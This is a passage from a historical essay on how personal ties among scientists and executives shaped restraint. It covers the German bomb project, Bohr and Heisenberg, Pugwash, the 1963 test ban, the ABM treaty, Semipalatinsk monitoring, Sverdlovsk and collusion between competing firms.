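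Historians disagree about whether the German scientists tried to build a bomb. Mark Walker, in *Hitler's Atomic Bomb* (2024), says the answer depends on what "try" means. The Nazi state never made the industrial effort a bomb required, but he thinks the scientists worked as hard as they could with what they had. Popp and colleagues reply that Germany never started a bomb programme at all. The uranium project cost about 10 million marks, compared with 2 billion for the V-2 rocket. Popp and de Klerk had earlier argued that the scientists held back on purpose, to avoid interesting politicians in a bomb. Inaction alone doesn't prove that motive, since scientists who thought a bomb was years away would have done just as little. On all these accounts, the physicists' self-censorship explains very little of Germany's failure.

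The best case for secrecy concerns a different document, the memorandum that Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, both refugees in Birmingham, wrote in March 1940. In it they worked out how a bomb made of nearly pure uranium-235 would explode. They gave it to British officials, and no German physicist saw it. Popp and colleagues consider the lack of any German equivalent the greatest obstacle to a German bomb. But they also think Heisenberg and his colleagues could have done the same calculation, which took Frisch and Peierls only a few days.

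### What Flerov learned from the silence

Secrecy also helped reveal the Western work on a bomb. In 1940 Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak had discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split without being hit by a neutron. In 1942 Flerov, by then a lieutenant in the Soviet air force, noticed that articles on nuclear fission had disappeared from foreign journals. According to a short biography by Scientific Russia, he concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a bomb. Igor Golovin, a Soviet physicist whom Ptak quotes, said that the lack of any American response to Flerov and Petrzhak's discovery had helped convince the Soviets of this. Flerov wrote to Stalin urging the Soviet Union to build a bomb too, and in 1943 the government recalled him from the front to work on it.

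Others besides Flerov helped start the Soviet programme. Maslov had already asked for military research on atomic energy in February 1941 (*Letter from V.A. Maslov to People's Commissar of Defence of USSR*), and Soviet spies in Britain were passing on far better evidence than missing articles. The silence was public knowledge anyway, since TIME magazine reported the "voluntary censorship" and the shrinking *Physical Review*.

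Peierls used the same method on Germany and reached the opposite conclusion. German physicists published about 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays during the war, and reading them made him fairly confident that Germany had no crash programme. He could draw this conclusion because he knew who the capable physicists were and what they would be doing if they were building a bomb. But the Germans might have been publishing to deceive, as Robert Oppenheimer, the head of the Los Alamos laboratory, warned about one German paper in 1944, and the Allies did not slow down.

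### Bohr and Heisenberg in Copenhagen

Nobody had yet proposed restraint to physicists on the other side of the war, though some of them were old friends. Werner Heisenberg had worked with Bohr in Copenhagen in the 1920s and was almost family. When war broke out, Heisenberg (1939) wrote to thank him "for all your friendship". Germany occupied Denmark in April 1940. By September 1941 Heisenberg was a leading figure in the German uranium project. He came to Copenhagen for a week that month to lecture at a German cultural institute that Bohr and his colleagues boycotted.

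Bohr and Heisenberg talked privately about atomic weapons, and their accounts of the conversation conflict. Heisenberg gave his account in letters to the journalist Robert Jungk in the 1950s, describing a proposal that physicists on both sides should not advance the production of atomic bombs. *Correspondence between Werner Heisenberg & Robert Jungk* (Simeon, 2012) reposts one of these letters. A Danish edition of Jungk's book printed part of Heisenberg's account, and after Bohr died, his family found an unsent reply in his copy.

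Bohr's draft *Bohr to Heisenberg 1956* actually dates from 1957 or 1958. In it, Bohr wrote that Heisenberg had been certain Germany would win the war, and had given the firm impression that Germany was doing everything it could to develop atomic weapons under his leadership. Bohr said he had listened in silence because, despite their friendship, they were "representatives of two sides engaged in mortal combat". His son Aage Bohr (1967) wrote in *The War Years and the Prospects Raised by the Atomic Weapons* that Heisenberg never mentioned any plan for mutual restraint.

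Bohr and Heisenberg could both be telling the truth. Heisenberg described the visit to a former colleague, Klaus Gottstein, in 1969. According to Gottstein (2002), in *New insights?*, Heisenberg began by saying that a bomb was possible and meant to go on to how difficult it was and what physicists might do about it, but Bohr broke off the conversation before he could. Heisenberg spoke vaguely because he could have been killed for discussing secret military work. Bohr was cautious because he thought the German police were watching him, and he could not imagine that Heisenberg had come without authorisation. Heisenberg's widow gave another version, in which he wanted to tell the Allies that Germany would not and could not build a bomb.

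The evidence is poor. The Niels Bohr Archive, in *Release of documents relating to 1941 Bohr-Heisenberg meeting*, advises caution because Bohr wrote his drafts at least sixteen years after the meeting, mostly in reaction to what others had written. Heisenberg also had good reasons to remember the visit favourably. The earliest record is a letter he wrote to his wife during the week of the visit, which The New York Review of Books (2003) published. It leaves out the talk about bombs, perhaps because he expected censors to read it. It describes an argument in which he found himself defending Germany, and a pleasant last evening when Bohr read aloud and Heisenberg played a Mozart sonata.

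Even a frank conversation would probably have achieved nothing. Heisenberg conceded to Jungk that mutual restraint would indirectly have favoured Hitler, because American physicists had far better equipment and so more to give up. Bohr could not have secured Allied restraint, since the occupation had cut him off and he did not know what the British and Americans were doing. He also had no way to check Heisenberg's word. The visit strengthened his mistaken impression that Germany was racing for a bomb.

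The historian Gerald Holton wrote that the meeting "changed nothing in history except their old friendship". But the friendship partly recovered. Gottstein points out that the two families visited each other after the war and went on holiday together in Greece. Bohr kept redrafting his letter until he died in 1962, apparently afraid of hurting Heisenberg.

### Bohr's appeal to Churchill

In the autumn of 1943 Bohr learned that the Germans planned to arrest him, and escaped to Sweden and then Britain. He visited Los Alamos, where he saw how far the Allies had got, and began to worry about an arms race with the Soviet Union. He wanted Britain and America to tell Stalin about the bomb before they used it, and to propose international control. *Not just Oppenheimer* (von Hippel, 2024) quotes a memorandum for President Roosevelt in which Bohr argued that an agreement would need openness about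 industry and military preparations and a guarantee of common security. He added that "personal connections between scientists" might provide a first unofficial contact. Bohr was therefore proposing to use personal ties to open talks, but to rely on inspection to make sure that countries kept their promises.

Bohr had a bad meeting with Winston Churchill in May 1944. He followed up on 22 May with a report (*Bohr Letter to Churchill*, 1944) that praised the cooperation between British and American scientists and warned of the competition to come. Roosevelt seemed interested when he saw Bohr that August, but Churchill vetoed the idea. The suggestion that scientists could prepare the ground angered him most. He told his science adviser that Bohr should be locked up, or at least made to see that he was "very near the edge of mortal crimes."

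Churchill's main evidence against Bohr was Bohr's acquaintances. The Soviet physicist Pyotr Kapitsa, whom Bohr knew from Cambridge, had written to invite him to Moscow. Bohr showed the letter to British intelligence and let them approve his reply. The tie might have made him a useful go-between, but the correspondence made his own side distrust him as a security risk. Stalin already knew about the bomb from spies, including Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos whom nobody there suspected. Western and Soviet scientists began meeting regularly about nuclear weapons only in 1957, when both sides already had hydrogen bombs.

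## What did the Cold War scientists' back channels achieve?

Bohr hoped in 1944 that scientists who knew one another could open talks between the Western governments and Moscow. Churchill blocked him, but in 1957 a group of scientists began holding East-West talks on their own initiative. Their Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs became the best-known Track II dialogue of the Cold War. Underwood (2009), in *Joseph Rotblat*, credits them with helping bring about the 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests and the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences. Christiansen and Simonen (2025), in *Pugwash in the 21st Century*, write more cautiously of a "modest impact on world politics".

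### Who came to Pugwash, and whom they could reach

In July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell read out a manifesto in London that Albert Einstein had signed shortly before he died. It warned that hydrogen bombs put humanity's future in doubt, and it called on scientists to meet. Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who had rejected Szilard's plan for secrecy in 1939, helped Russell draft it. *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War* (Kraft, Nehring and Sachse, 2018) reports that in 1957, 22 scientists from ten countries, including four Soviet scientists, met on the estate of the industrialist Cyrus Eaton in Pugwash, a fishing village in Nova Scotia.

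A small committee chose whom to invite, often on the recommendation of earlier participants. Its central figure was Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist who had left the American bomb project in 1944. *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs* (Kraft and Sachse, 2020) describes how the committee encouraged frankness. Participants spoke for themselves rather than for their governments, and nobody was supposed to reveal afterwards who had said what. The public saw only a general statement. Organisers also arranged picnics and concerts, and kept small rooms free for private conversations.

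Attendance had grown to 175 by 1962, which was too many for detailed work. Kubbig (1996), in *Communicators in the Cold War*, argues that the scientists needed smaller meetings to influence policy, and gives much of the credit to a US–Soviet study group that participants first proposed at the 1960 Moscow conference. Paul Doty, a Harvard biochemist, led its American side from 1962 to 1975.

Soviet committee members such as Aleksandr Topchiev belonged to their country's elite and had direct links to the Kremlin. Rotblat and the American biophysicist Eugene Rabinowitch were close to Topchiev but were outsiders to their own governments. They relied on better-connected colleagues such as Jerome Wiesner, who attended the Moscow conference and became President Kennedy's science adviser a few weeks later.

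The US government was slow to see the Pugwash conferences as useful. American and Soviet officials tended to dismiss the scientists as amateurs, according to *Unarmed Forces*, a Physics Today review of a 1999 book by the political scientist Matthew Evangelista. In the early 1960s the State Department forbade members of an official advisory board to hold separate meetings with Soviet scientists under Pugwash's name.

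Money was short too. According to Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded research on the history of philanthropy, the American group wanted $50,000 for 1963 but got by on about half that in most years. Pugwash had broken with Eaton, its first sponsor, because his friendly relations with Khrushchev exposed it to accusations of communist sympathies. Bohr's acquaintance with Kapitsa had caused him similar trouble in 1944. The conferences survived, and in July 2026 Pugwash published a report on a workshop about AI and nuclear weapons.

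### What did scientists contribute to the 1963 test ban?

In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific spread radioactive fallout over a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died. Public alarm pushed the nuclear powers to consider a ban on testing, but they would need a way to detect cheating. In the summer of 1958 American, British and Soviet scientists met in Geneva at their governments' request and agreed on a system of monitoring stations inside one another's countries.

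The agreement soon broke down, according to *Arms Control Physics* by the physicist Frank von Hippel. When diplomats took over that autumn, the American delegation presented new data suggesting that the system would need more stations. It also asked whether a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The Soviet side had kept its scientists under tight political control, and found it hard to believe that a government would change its position because of a scientific finding.

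The scientists also split along national lines. Physics Today reports that American experts consistently stressed the limits of monitoring, while Soviet experts used the same data to argue that it would work. The data were uncertain enough to support either view, so a shared training in physics did not settle the question.

Pugwash made a more specific contribution in September 1962, when American and Soviet participants proposed sealed, automatic seismic stations that would reduce the need for foreign inspectors. Khrushchev took up the idea that December in a letter to Kennedy, offering to accept three such stations and two or three inspections a year. He thought this met American terms because he understood that American officials had privately called two to four inspections enough. He felt cheated when the Americans denied this and asked for eight to ten, later seven. As with George V's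 remark to Prince Henry in 1914, an informal comment had come to be understood as a commitment by the time it reached the leader.

Kennedy and Khrushchev settled in August 1963 for a ban on tests everywhere except underground. Each could detect tests in the air from outside the other's territory, so the treaty needed neither inspectors nor the scientists' work on underground tests, which had been their hardest problem. The Arms Control Association's *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too* says Pugwash laid the groundwork for the treaty. That may be true in that years of discussion had made a ban familiar to officials on both sides, but the Cuban missile crisis and fear of fallout gave both leaders stronger reasons to sign.

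Scientists could also press for a ban without any tie to the other side. The American chemist Linus Pauling and his allies collected 11,000 scientists' signatures against atmospheric testing. In 1961 Andrei Sakharov, who had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, told Khrushchev in person that most of the planned tests were unnecessary. According to von Hippel, Khrushchev answered that he would be "a jellyfish" if he listened to people like Sakharov.

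### The argument against missile defence

The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty is a better test of the scientists' influence, because its main idea was new to the Soviets and historians can trace how it passed from one group to the next. In the early 1960s both superpowers were developing interceptors to shoot down incoming missiles. Some American scientists had concluded that defending cities against nuclear attack would make both countries less safe.

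Missile defences on both sides make striking first more tempting. Suppose each side has 1,000 warheads, and a surprise attack would destroy 600 of the victim's. Without defences, the attacker has to expect 400 warheads in reply. If each side can stop 300 warheads, only 100 would get through, and a leader in a crisis might think he could survive that. If he waited and the other side struck first, as many as 700 could get through.

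Missile defences also encourage each side to build more missiles. To be sure of landing 400 warheads after a surprise attack, a country facing such defences would need 700 warheads left after the attack, and therefore 1,750 before it. This buildup began before anyone had a working defence, since the prospect of Soviet interceptors was one reason the United States developed missiles that carried several warheads each.

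### How good is the evidence that Soviet leaders listened?

Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* makes the fullest case that Pugwash scientists changed Soviet policy. The argument has four steps, and the evidence for each is weaker than for the one before.

| Step | Main evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| American scientists conclude that defences feed the arms race | Their papers, articles and testimony | Very strong |
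| Contact with them persuades Soviet scientists | Americans who saw a leading Soviet scientist change his mind | Strong for a few people |
| Soviet scientists tell their leaders | Their positions and connections, but hardly any records of conversations | Moderate |
| The argument changes Soviet policy | The timing, and claims by people who took part | Weak |

Americans worked out the argument at home and brought it to the Soviets through Pugwash. In January 1964 American participants presented it at a conference in India. Mikhail Millionshchikov, a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences who led the Soviet Pugwash group, seems to have been deeply sceptical. He was more sympathetic later that year, after several informal meetings with Americans, and two Americans who knew him before and after thought the meetings had changed his mind. Von Hippel says the Americans also won over Lev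 Artsimovich, the head of the Soviet fusion programme, in 1964.

Soviet scientists could have read the same argument in American journals, and some did. Sakharov, who was not part of the Pugwash circle, urged the Soviet leadership in July 1967 to accept an American proposal to limit defences. But he was unusually independent, and personal contact probably helped persuade others. American articles discussed what was good for the United States, whereas in conversation an American could explain why limits would also be good for the Soviet Union. A Soviet scientist might also suspect that the argument was a trick to keep his country undefended, and would be less suspicious if it came from a colleague he had known for years.

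The best sign that the Americans had really persuaded their Soviet counterparts came two decades later. In *Gorbachev's unofficial arms-control advisers*, von Hippel (2013) recalls that a group of Soviet scientists wrote to the Federation of American Scientists after Reagan announced his missile defence programme in 1983. They pointed out that American physicists had once convinced senior Soviet physicists that such defences were futile, and asked whether the Americans had changed their minds. The letter was partly meant to flatter people whose help they wanted, but these scientists later used the same argument against Soviet defence projects.

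It is harder to show what the Soviet leaders heard. The scientists had personal and institutional links to the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, to the prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, and to members of the government's commission on arms control. Soviet officials attended a meeting of Doty's study group in December 1967. Earlier that year, a Soviet scientist and a Soviet military official disagreed about missile defence in front of foreigners at a Pugwash conference, and their disagreement drew the leaders' attention. There is very little evidence that anyone put the argument directly to Brezhnev or Kosygin, but the government was so secretive that the lack of records means little.

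Evangelista searched the archives of the Academy, the Foreign Ministry and the Communist Party in Moscow. According to notes of a 1994 conversation with him (Russian Peace and Democracy, *Matthew Evangelista, 1994*), he found less than one might hope. In *Article Review Forum No. 852* (Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues, 2019), he singles out one document as particularly valuable, a draft report on 15 years of Pugwash that Millionshchikov wrote in September 1972. Millionshchikov credited the informal discussions with contributing to the treaty both governments had signed four months earlier. But he was trying to persuade the Academy to keep supporting Pugwash, so he had a reason to exaggerate.

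Most other testimony has the same weakness. In Peace Magazine's *The impact of Pugwash*, Rotblat, who was not a neutral judge, described the conferences as an education for Soviet and American scientists and cited missile defence as a case where the results were visible. Rubinson (2019), in *Pugwash literature review*, explains that historians have trouble finding better evidence because the meetings were private, the organisation was complicated, and it left no central archive.

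### Kosygin's answer at Glassboro

The Americans put the argument directly to a Soviet leader in June 1967, three years after the conversations with Millionshchikov. Kosygin met President Lyndon Johnson at a college in Glassboro, New Jersey, a few weeks after the Six-Day War (Foreign Service Journal, 2020). Over lunch, Johnson's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, explained why Soviet defences would force the United States to build more missiles. By McNamara's account, Kosygin was furious and replied that defence was moral and attack immoral.

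Kosygin's reaction is hard to reconcile with the idea that the scientists had already won over the Soviet leadership. Perhaps nobody had explained the argument to him, or he had heard it and disagreed. He may also have understood it and been bargaining. The Soviet Union had about 570 intercontinental missiles in 1967 and the United States more than 1,000, so an early freeze on defences might have helped the United States.

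The Soviet government agreed to negotiate in 1968, and when talks began in November 1969 its delegates soon showed interest in strict limits on defences. The scientists had kept meeting in the meantime, and Kosygin might have taken the argument more seriously from Soviet academicians than from the American defence secretary. But the Soviets had also nearly caught up with the United States in missiles, and the system they were building around Moscow was performing badly. Leaders who thought that defences wouldn't work would lose little by giving them up, and would gain an agreement that improved relations with Washington.

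The last step in the table depends on how pessimistic Soviet experts had become. If they all thought effective defence was impossible, the leaders would probably have accepted limits without hearing the scientists' argument about arms races. If some were still hopeful, that argument may have been decisive. The surviving evidence doesn't clearly favour either view. Suppose there is a 90% chance that contact with Americans changed the Soviet scientists' minds, an 80% chance that they passed the argument on, and a 50% chance that it made the difference. The chance that the dialogue was decisive is then 36%. These figures are illustrative, but they show how the whole claim can be doubtful even when each step seems plausible.

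Kubbig is more confident and writes that the scientists radically changed Moscow's position. He may be right about the Soviet side, but the treaty also needed American consent. Many people in American suburbs objected to having interceptors nearby, since each carried a nuclear warhead about 300 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The physicists Richard Garwin and Hans Bethe, both government advisers, published an article explaining how decoys could defeat the system. By 1969 the Senate was so divided that Vice President Spiro Agnew had to cast the deciding vote for the system. Von Hippel thinks President Richard Nixon then decided to trade it away while he could still get something in return. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) finds that Nixon's administration wanted several things from the treaty, including an advantage over the Soviets.

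### Semipalatinsk: from acquaintance to verification

Scientists' ties had a clearer effect in 1986. Mikhail Gorbachev had stopped Soviet nuclear tests the previous August and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration refused, partly on the grounds that nobody could verify such a moratorium.

Evgeny Velikhov, a fusion physicist who had succeeded Millionshchikov as a vice-president of the Academy, advised Gorbachev. He knew many American physicists and had often visited a fusion laboratory at Princeton, where von Hippel taught. He and von Hippel had met in 1983. In the autumn of 1985, at a conference in Copenhagen for the centenary of Bohr's birth, Velikhov suggested to von Hippel that a private foreign group might check that the Soviets had stopped testing.

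Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the American environmental organisation Natural Resources Defense Council, had a similar idea. He wrote to Reagan and Gorbachev early in 1986 to propose private monitoring stations in both countries, but the Soviet foreign ministry rejected the proposal. A colleague advised him to try the Academy of Sciences instead, and its delegates liked the plan when he met them in Virginia in March.

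In April von Hippel went to Moscow with parliamentarians who wanted Gorbachev to extend the moratorium. They exchanged polite statements with the foreign minister, and von Hippel could not tell whether they had achieved anything. He then took them to see Velikhov, who asked at once whether they had any good ideas. By the end of the meeting, Velikhov and von Hippel had agreed to hold a workshop the following month.

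Three groups brought plans to the workshop. One needed the US government's support and another needed the United States to join the moratorium, so only Cochran's organisation could start immediately. It agreed with the Academy to set up three seismic stations around each country's main test site. By July American seismologists were recording in Kazakhstan, about 100 kilometres from the Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk.

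The speed mattered when Velikhov explained the project to the Politburo. Many members objected to letting Americans in when the United States had offered nothing in return. Gorbachev asked Velikhov whether the project should go ahead. Velikhov later told von Hippel he had replied that the Americans were "already here".

Two of Velikhov's relationships made this possible. He knew American scientists he could call on as partners, and his closeness to Gorbachev got the project past the foreign ministry and the Politburo. Robert Kennedy's tie to his brother had mattered in much the same way in 1962. Most importantly, the scientists used their relationship to set up monitoring that did not depend on it. A seismometer would record an explosion even if Velikhov was lying, and Americans who had never met him could read the results.

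The stations were less necessary for detection than the Reagan administration's objections implied. In 1979 instruments in Norway had picked up a half-kiloton chemical explosion at Semipalatinsk, 4,000 kilometres away, during an earthquake elsewhere. The project mainly proved that the Soviet Union would accept foreign monitors on its soil, a year before Reagan and Gorbachev signed their missile treaty in Washington. Von Hippel, who helped to arrange the project, thinks it had more political effect than the moratorium itself.

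The scientists' back channels did not end nuclear testing at once. The House of Representatives voted for a joint moratorium with inspections, but Reagan refused, and the Soviets resumed testing in February 1987. They carried out their last test in October 1990, and Congress imposed a moratorium on American tests two years later.

Velikhov and Cochran used their relationship to settle other disputes about facts. The Pentagon had published an ominous drawing of a laser site at Sary Shagan in Kazakhstan, which it described as part of a Soviet missile defence programme. In 1987 Velikhov asked for permission to show the site to Americans, and he received it in 1989. The visitors, von Hippel among them, found a laser with an output of 20 kilowatts. The United States was then testing one in the megawatt range, and American weapons experts who saw the photographs dismissed the Soviet laser as a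 toy.

In 1987, Velikhov invited Cochran to bring congressmen and journalists to another site, a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The visit confirmed an American accusation that the radar was in a location the 1972 treaty prohibited, and the next year the Soviet government offered to dismantle it.

### Ho Chi Minh's French friend

Pugwash also opened a channel between countries at war with each other. In June 1967 some of its leaders met in Paris and discussed the Vietnam War with Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor and adviser to the American government. Herbert Marcovich, a French biologist, offered to carry a message to Hanoi. He knew nobody in Hanoi, but his friend Raymond Aubrac did.

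Aubrac, a hero of the French Resistance, had let Ho Chi Minh stay at his house near Paris in 1946, when Ho was negotiating with France over Vietnam's independence. Ho became a kind of godfather to Aubrac's newborn daughter. No American official had such access to Ho, the North Vietnamese president. Ho received Aubrac warmly in Hanoi in July 1967 but left the business of the visit to his prime minister, Pham Van Dong.

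Marcovich and Aubrac asked whether North Vietnam would negotiate if the United States stopped bombing it. Dong insisted that the bombing end first, but he made it easier for Johnson to agree by not requiring a public announcement. In August Johnson approved a reply offering to stop the bombing on the understanding that productive talks would follow promptly. The United States would assume that North Vietnam would not use the pause to send more troops and supplies south.

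Just before the two Frenchmen were due to deliver this message, the weather cleared and American aircraft bombed the Hanoi area heavily. Hanoi refused to let the Frenchmen return, so they had to pass messages through its representative in Paris. The North Vietnamese said the offer still contained conditions and that the Americans were making it while escalating the war, and the channel had ended by late October.

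The Caravan credits Pugwash with helping to arrange back-channel talks to end the war, which is fair but incomplete. Through his friendship with Ho, Aubrac got an offer to Hanoi and brought back a useful clarification of its terms. But Ho did not trust Johnson as he trusted Aubrac, and Aubrac could not restrain the American bombing or promise that the United States would. Johnson himself had not coordinated the bombing with his message to Hanoi.

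Ho was also a less useful friend than he seemed, because he was 77 and in poor health, and other men, above all the party secretary Le Duan, now controlled the war. They were preparing the Tet Offensive, a large attack on South Vietnamese cities that began in January 1968. Both governments still hoped to improve their position by fighting, so they might have rejected compromise even without the bombing. Johnson offered almost the same terms publicly in September 1967. Official talks began in Paris in May 1968, after he reduced the bombing, but the war continued until 1975.

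### Were the Soviet scientists free to speak?

Western critics called Pugwash a communist front. The Soviet government chose the Soviet delegates, tried to dictate what they said, and hoped to use the conferences for propaganda. At least one Soviet participant worked for the KGB. The Soviet scientists' warmth towards their Western colleagues was therefore poor evidence of what their government intended.

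Western participants were not fully independent either. Evangelista and colleagues point out that some American delegates kept in close touch with the White House, partly because this made them more interesting to their foreign counterparts. A scientist whom no government trusted could speak freely but had little chance of influencing anyone. The Soviet delegates were useful to the Americans because they had influence at home, which they had because the state considered them loyal.

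Official control also matters less when the listener can check the message himself. Millionshchikov could work through the argument against missile defence, and it would have been just as sound if the CIA had sent it. But when the message is about what is happening inside a closed laboratory, the listener has to rely on the honesty of the speaker and of whoever informed him. Bolshakov's false assurance about Cuba and the Soviet explanation of a 1979 epidemic both required this kind of trust.

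### Matthew Meselson and the anthrax at Sverdlovsk

In April 1979, anthrax killed more than 60 people in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals. American intelligence officials suspected an accident at a military laboratory there, but Soviet officials blamed the deaths on infected meat. The Soviet Union had signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which banned such weapons but did not provide for inspections.

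The American government consulted Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had helped persuade Nixon to renounce biological weapons in 1969 and who took part in Pugwash's work on the subject. Meselson thought the Soviet explanation plausible. He asked for permission to investigate at the site, and in 1986 he discussed the outbreak with Soviet health officials in Moscow. In 1988 he brought several of them to the United States, where they described autopsies and blamed contaminated cattle feed. Meselson said publicly that their account was consistent with what scientists knew about anthrax.

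The account was false. In 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, said the military had been responsible. Meselson took a team to the city that year, and they worked out where the victims had been in early April 1979. Nearly all had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind from the military laboratory, and farm animals had died farther along the same line. The team published the evidence in *Science* in 1994.

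By then it was also clear that the Soviet Union had greatly expanded its biological weapons programme after signing the convention. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, many of them at supposedly civilian research institutes. One of its early promoters was Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biologist who, like Millionshchikov and Velikhov, was a vice-president of the Academy of Sciences. An American scientist with connections to the Academy's leadership could therefore meet people who were hiding a weapons programme as easily as people who wanted to limit one.

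Meselson's scepticism about American intelligence had some basis. In the early 1980s Washington accused the Soviets of supplying a toxic "yellow rain" that fell on villages in Southeast Asia, and he helped to show that the samples were probably bee droppings. He also did more than anyone else to establish the truth about Sverdlovsk, but only after the Soviet state had collapsed and he could question victims' families. Until then, professional contacts and expert testimony, without access to the site, were not enough to expose the lie.

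Underwood also gives Pugwash some credit for the Biological Weapons Convention. If that is right, the scientists helped produce a treaty that one side almost immediately began to violate on a huge scale, and their contacts did not reveal the violation. The test ban and the missile treaty fared better largely because each side could watch for violations with seismometers, aircraft and satellites.

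### Did arms control protect the arsenals?

The historian Benjamin Wilson questions the value of the scientists' successes. He argues that scientists who worked on arms control helped to sustain the arsenals they wanted to limit, the *Harvard Gazette* reported in November 2025. The 1972 treaty lends this some support, since it rested on the idea that each side's ability to destroy the other made both safer. By restricting defences, it ensured that offensive missiles would get through.

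Some participants recognised the problem. In *Reflections 1957-2003*, Adams recalled that arms control was a way of making nuclear weapons "more acceptable because they could be controlled a bit," and never a repudiation of them. Japanese scientists in Pugwash wanted to abolish the weapons, and complained in the 1960s that the Americans and Soviets took deterrence for granted. The friendly understanding between the two largest groups had made it harder for outsiders to make more radical demands.

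The test ban is further evidence for Wilson's view. The United States tested nuclear weapons only underground after the 1963 treaty, and carried out roughly twice as many tests as it had before. With the fallout gone, fewer people protested. Von Hippel suggests this may be why the public responded more weakly to Gorbachev's moratorium in 1985 than to the one that began in 1958.

Still, what the treaties achieved depends on what governments would have done without them. Neither superpower was prepared to give up its nuclear weapons in 1963 or 1972. Without the test ban, they would probably have gone on testing in the atmosphere, exposing everyone to more radioactive fallout. The case for the missile treaty is weaker. It limited each country to two defensive sites, and from 1974 to one with 100 interceptors, but neither had firm plans for a nationwide defence against a full-scale attack. Soviet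 warheads kept multiplying, and both countries were on the way to about 10,000 on long-range missiles. The treaty did make later negotiations easier, because the two governments had agreed, at least in public, on what made their arsenals dangerous.

Large reductions came only after 1987, and since then the two countries have dismantled more than four-fifths of their warheads. Gorbachev told Rotblat that Pugwash scientists had been crucial in shaping his views on nuclear weapons, according to the review that Open Philanthropy summarises. But the Soviet economy also could not support the arms race, and several thousand of the dismantled warheads left service because the Soviet Union collapsed.

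## Do friendships between competing executives help firms coordinate, and is that legal?

Most of the people in the earlier cases acted for governments or tried to influence them. The frontier AI labs are mostly companies, and companies also restrain themselves together at times, usually to keep prices up. Studies of how executives do this provide evidence on personal ties that is in one respect better than the evidence from diplomacy, because revenue is easier to measure than peace. But companies may commit a crime by reaching the kind of understanding that would be considered good diplomacy between governments.

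### Friendships among Sydney's hotel managers

The best-known study is Paul Ingram and Peter Roberts's *Friendships among Competitors in the Sydney Hotel Industry* (2000). They asked the managers of about 40 hotels which of the others were their friends, and compared the answers with each hotel's yield, or revenue per available room. A hotel with 100 rooms that sells 80 of them at A$150 has a yield of A$120. Yield is a better measure than price or occupancy alone because a manager can fill more rooms by charging less.

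After allowing for other differences between hotels, Ingram and Roberts found that those whose managers had more friends among competitors had higher yields. They estimated that these friendships added about A$2.25 million a year to the typical hotel's revenue.

Friendships between competing hotel managers could raise revenue in three ways. A manager whose hotel is full can send guests to a friend, who will return the favour. Friends also tell each other about demand and troublesome customers. And a manager may hesitate to undercut a friend. Guests may benefit from the referrals and shared information, but they pay more when managers avoid undercutting each other. The study doesn't show how much of the extra revenue came from each of the three.

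Friendships were worth more when a manager's friends were also friends with one another. Suppose a tour operator tells a manager that a rival has offered a lower rate. If the rival is a friend, she can ask him, but he may not admit it. If her friends all know each other, she can compare what several of them have heard, and the tour operator will find it harder to play the hotels off against each other. Cheating is also riskier. A manager with four friends who are strangers to each other can cheat one without the rest finding out. If all four are friends, the news can travel through six more friendships.

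Ingram and Roberts also found that managers were more likely to be friends if their hotels competed directly. This is the selection problem again, since managers may befriend the people they can gain most from. Successful managers may also attract more friends, and a survey taken at one time cannot rule that out. The study of royal deaths described earlier has a stronger design because nobody chose when those ties would end.

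The stakes were also low. Hotel managers who are friends deal with each other every week, and one who loses a booking out of loyalty to the other can win the next one, but an AI company that gives up its lead may not get it back.

### Judge Gary's dinners

Steel executives tried something similar for a whole national industry. Elbert Gary chaired United States Steel, which made about two thirds of American steel when it was founded in 1901. Steelmakers usually cut prices when demand fell, and a financial panic in October 1907 threatened to start another price war. On 20 November, Gary invited the heads of the rival companies to dinner at the Waldorf-Astoria hotel in New York. They discussed the prices they meant to charge and set up committees to stay in touch, but signed no contract and agreed on no penalties. More dinners followed until early 1911.

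Gary told his guests that the "respect and affectionate regard" they had come to feel for one another was better than written promises. Prices held up better in the slump of 1908 than in earlier ones. But some smaller companies were quietly selling below their announced prices, and in February 1909 US Steel gave up and said it would match the lower prices. Prices then fell sharply. The dinners resumed later that year, when demand had recovered and the companies lost less by not cutting prices.

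The federal government sued in October 1911 to break up US Steel, and in March 1920 the Supreme Court ruled for the company by four votes to three. The majority criticized the dinners, repeating a lower court's description of them as "pools without penalties" (a pool is an agreement to share out a market) and acknowledging that their purpose was to control prices. But it was deciding whether to dissolve the company, and US Steel had stopped the dinners nine months before the suit. The majority even counted the dinners in the company's favour, reasoning that a company able to set prices alone would not have needed its competitors' help. The ruling therefore does not protect executives who reach an understanding over dinner and are still keeping to it when someone sues.

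Steady prices also helped US Steel's rivals to expand. By 1911 its share of American steel had fallen to little more than half.

### Why some cartels last and others collapse

A cartel is an agreement among competitors to keep prices up or output down. Each member has a reason to cheat, and in a standard model the temptation depends on how many members there are and how quickly they notice cheating.

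Suppose *n* identical firms agree on a price and share the market's profit equally. A firm that cheats by charging slightly less takes the whole profit for *T* months, until the others notice and start a price war that leaves every firm with no profit from then on. If δ is again the discount factor, now for one month, keeping the agreement is at least as profitable as cheating when δ<sup>*T*</sup> ≥ 1 − 1/*n*. With two firms that notice cheating after one month, δ has to be at least 0.5. With four firms it has to be at least 0.75, and if those four take four months to notice, at least 0.93. More members and slower detection each make the agreement harder to keep, whatever the members think of each other.

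Margaret Levenstein and Valerie Suslow reviewed studies of real cartels in *What Determines Cartel Success?* (2006). The average cartel lasted about five years, but many fell apart within a year and some survived for decades. Cheating broke them up only occasionally. The biggest problems were new competitors and changes in the market that forced members to renegotiate. The cartels that lasted had usually set up an organisation to monitor members and adjust the terms.

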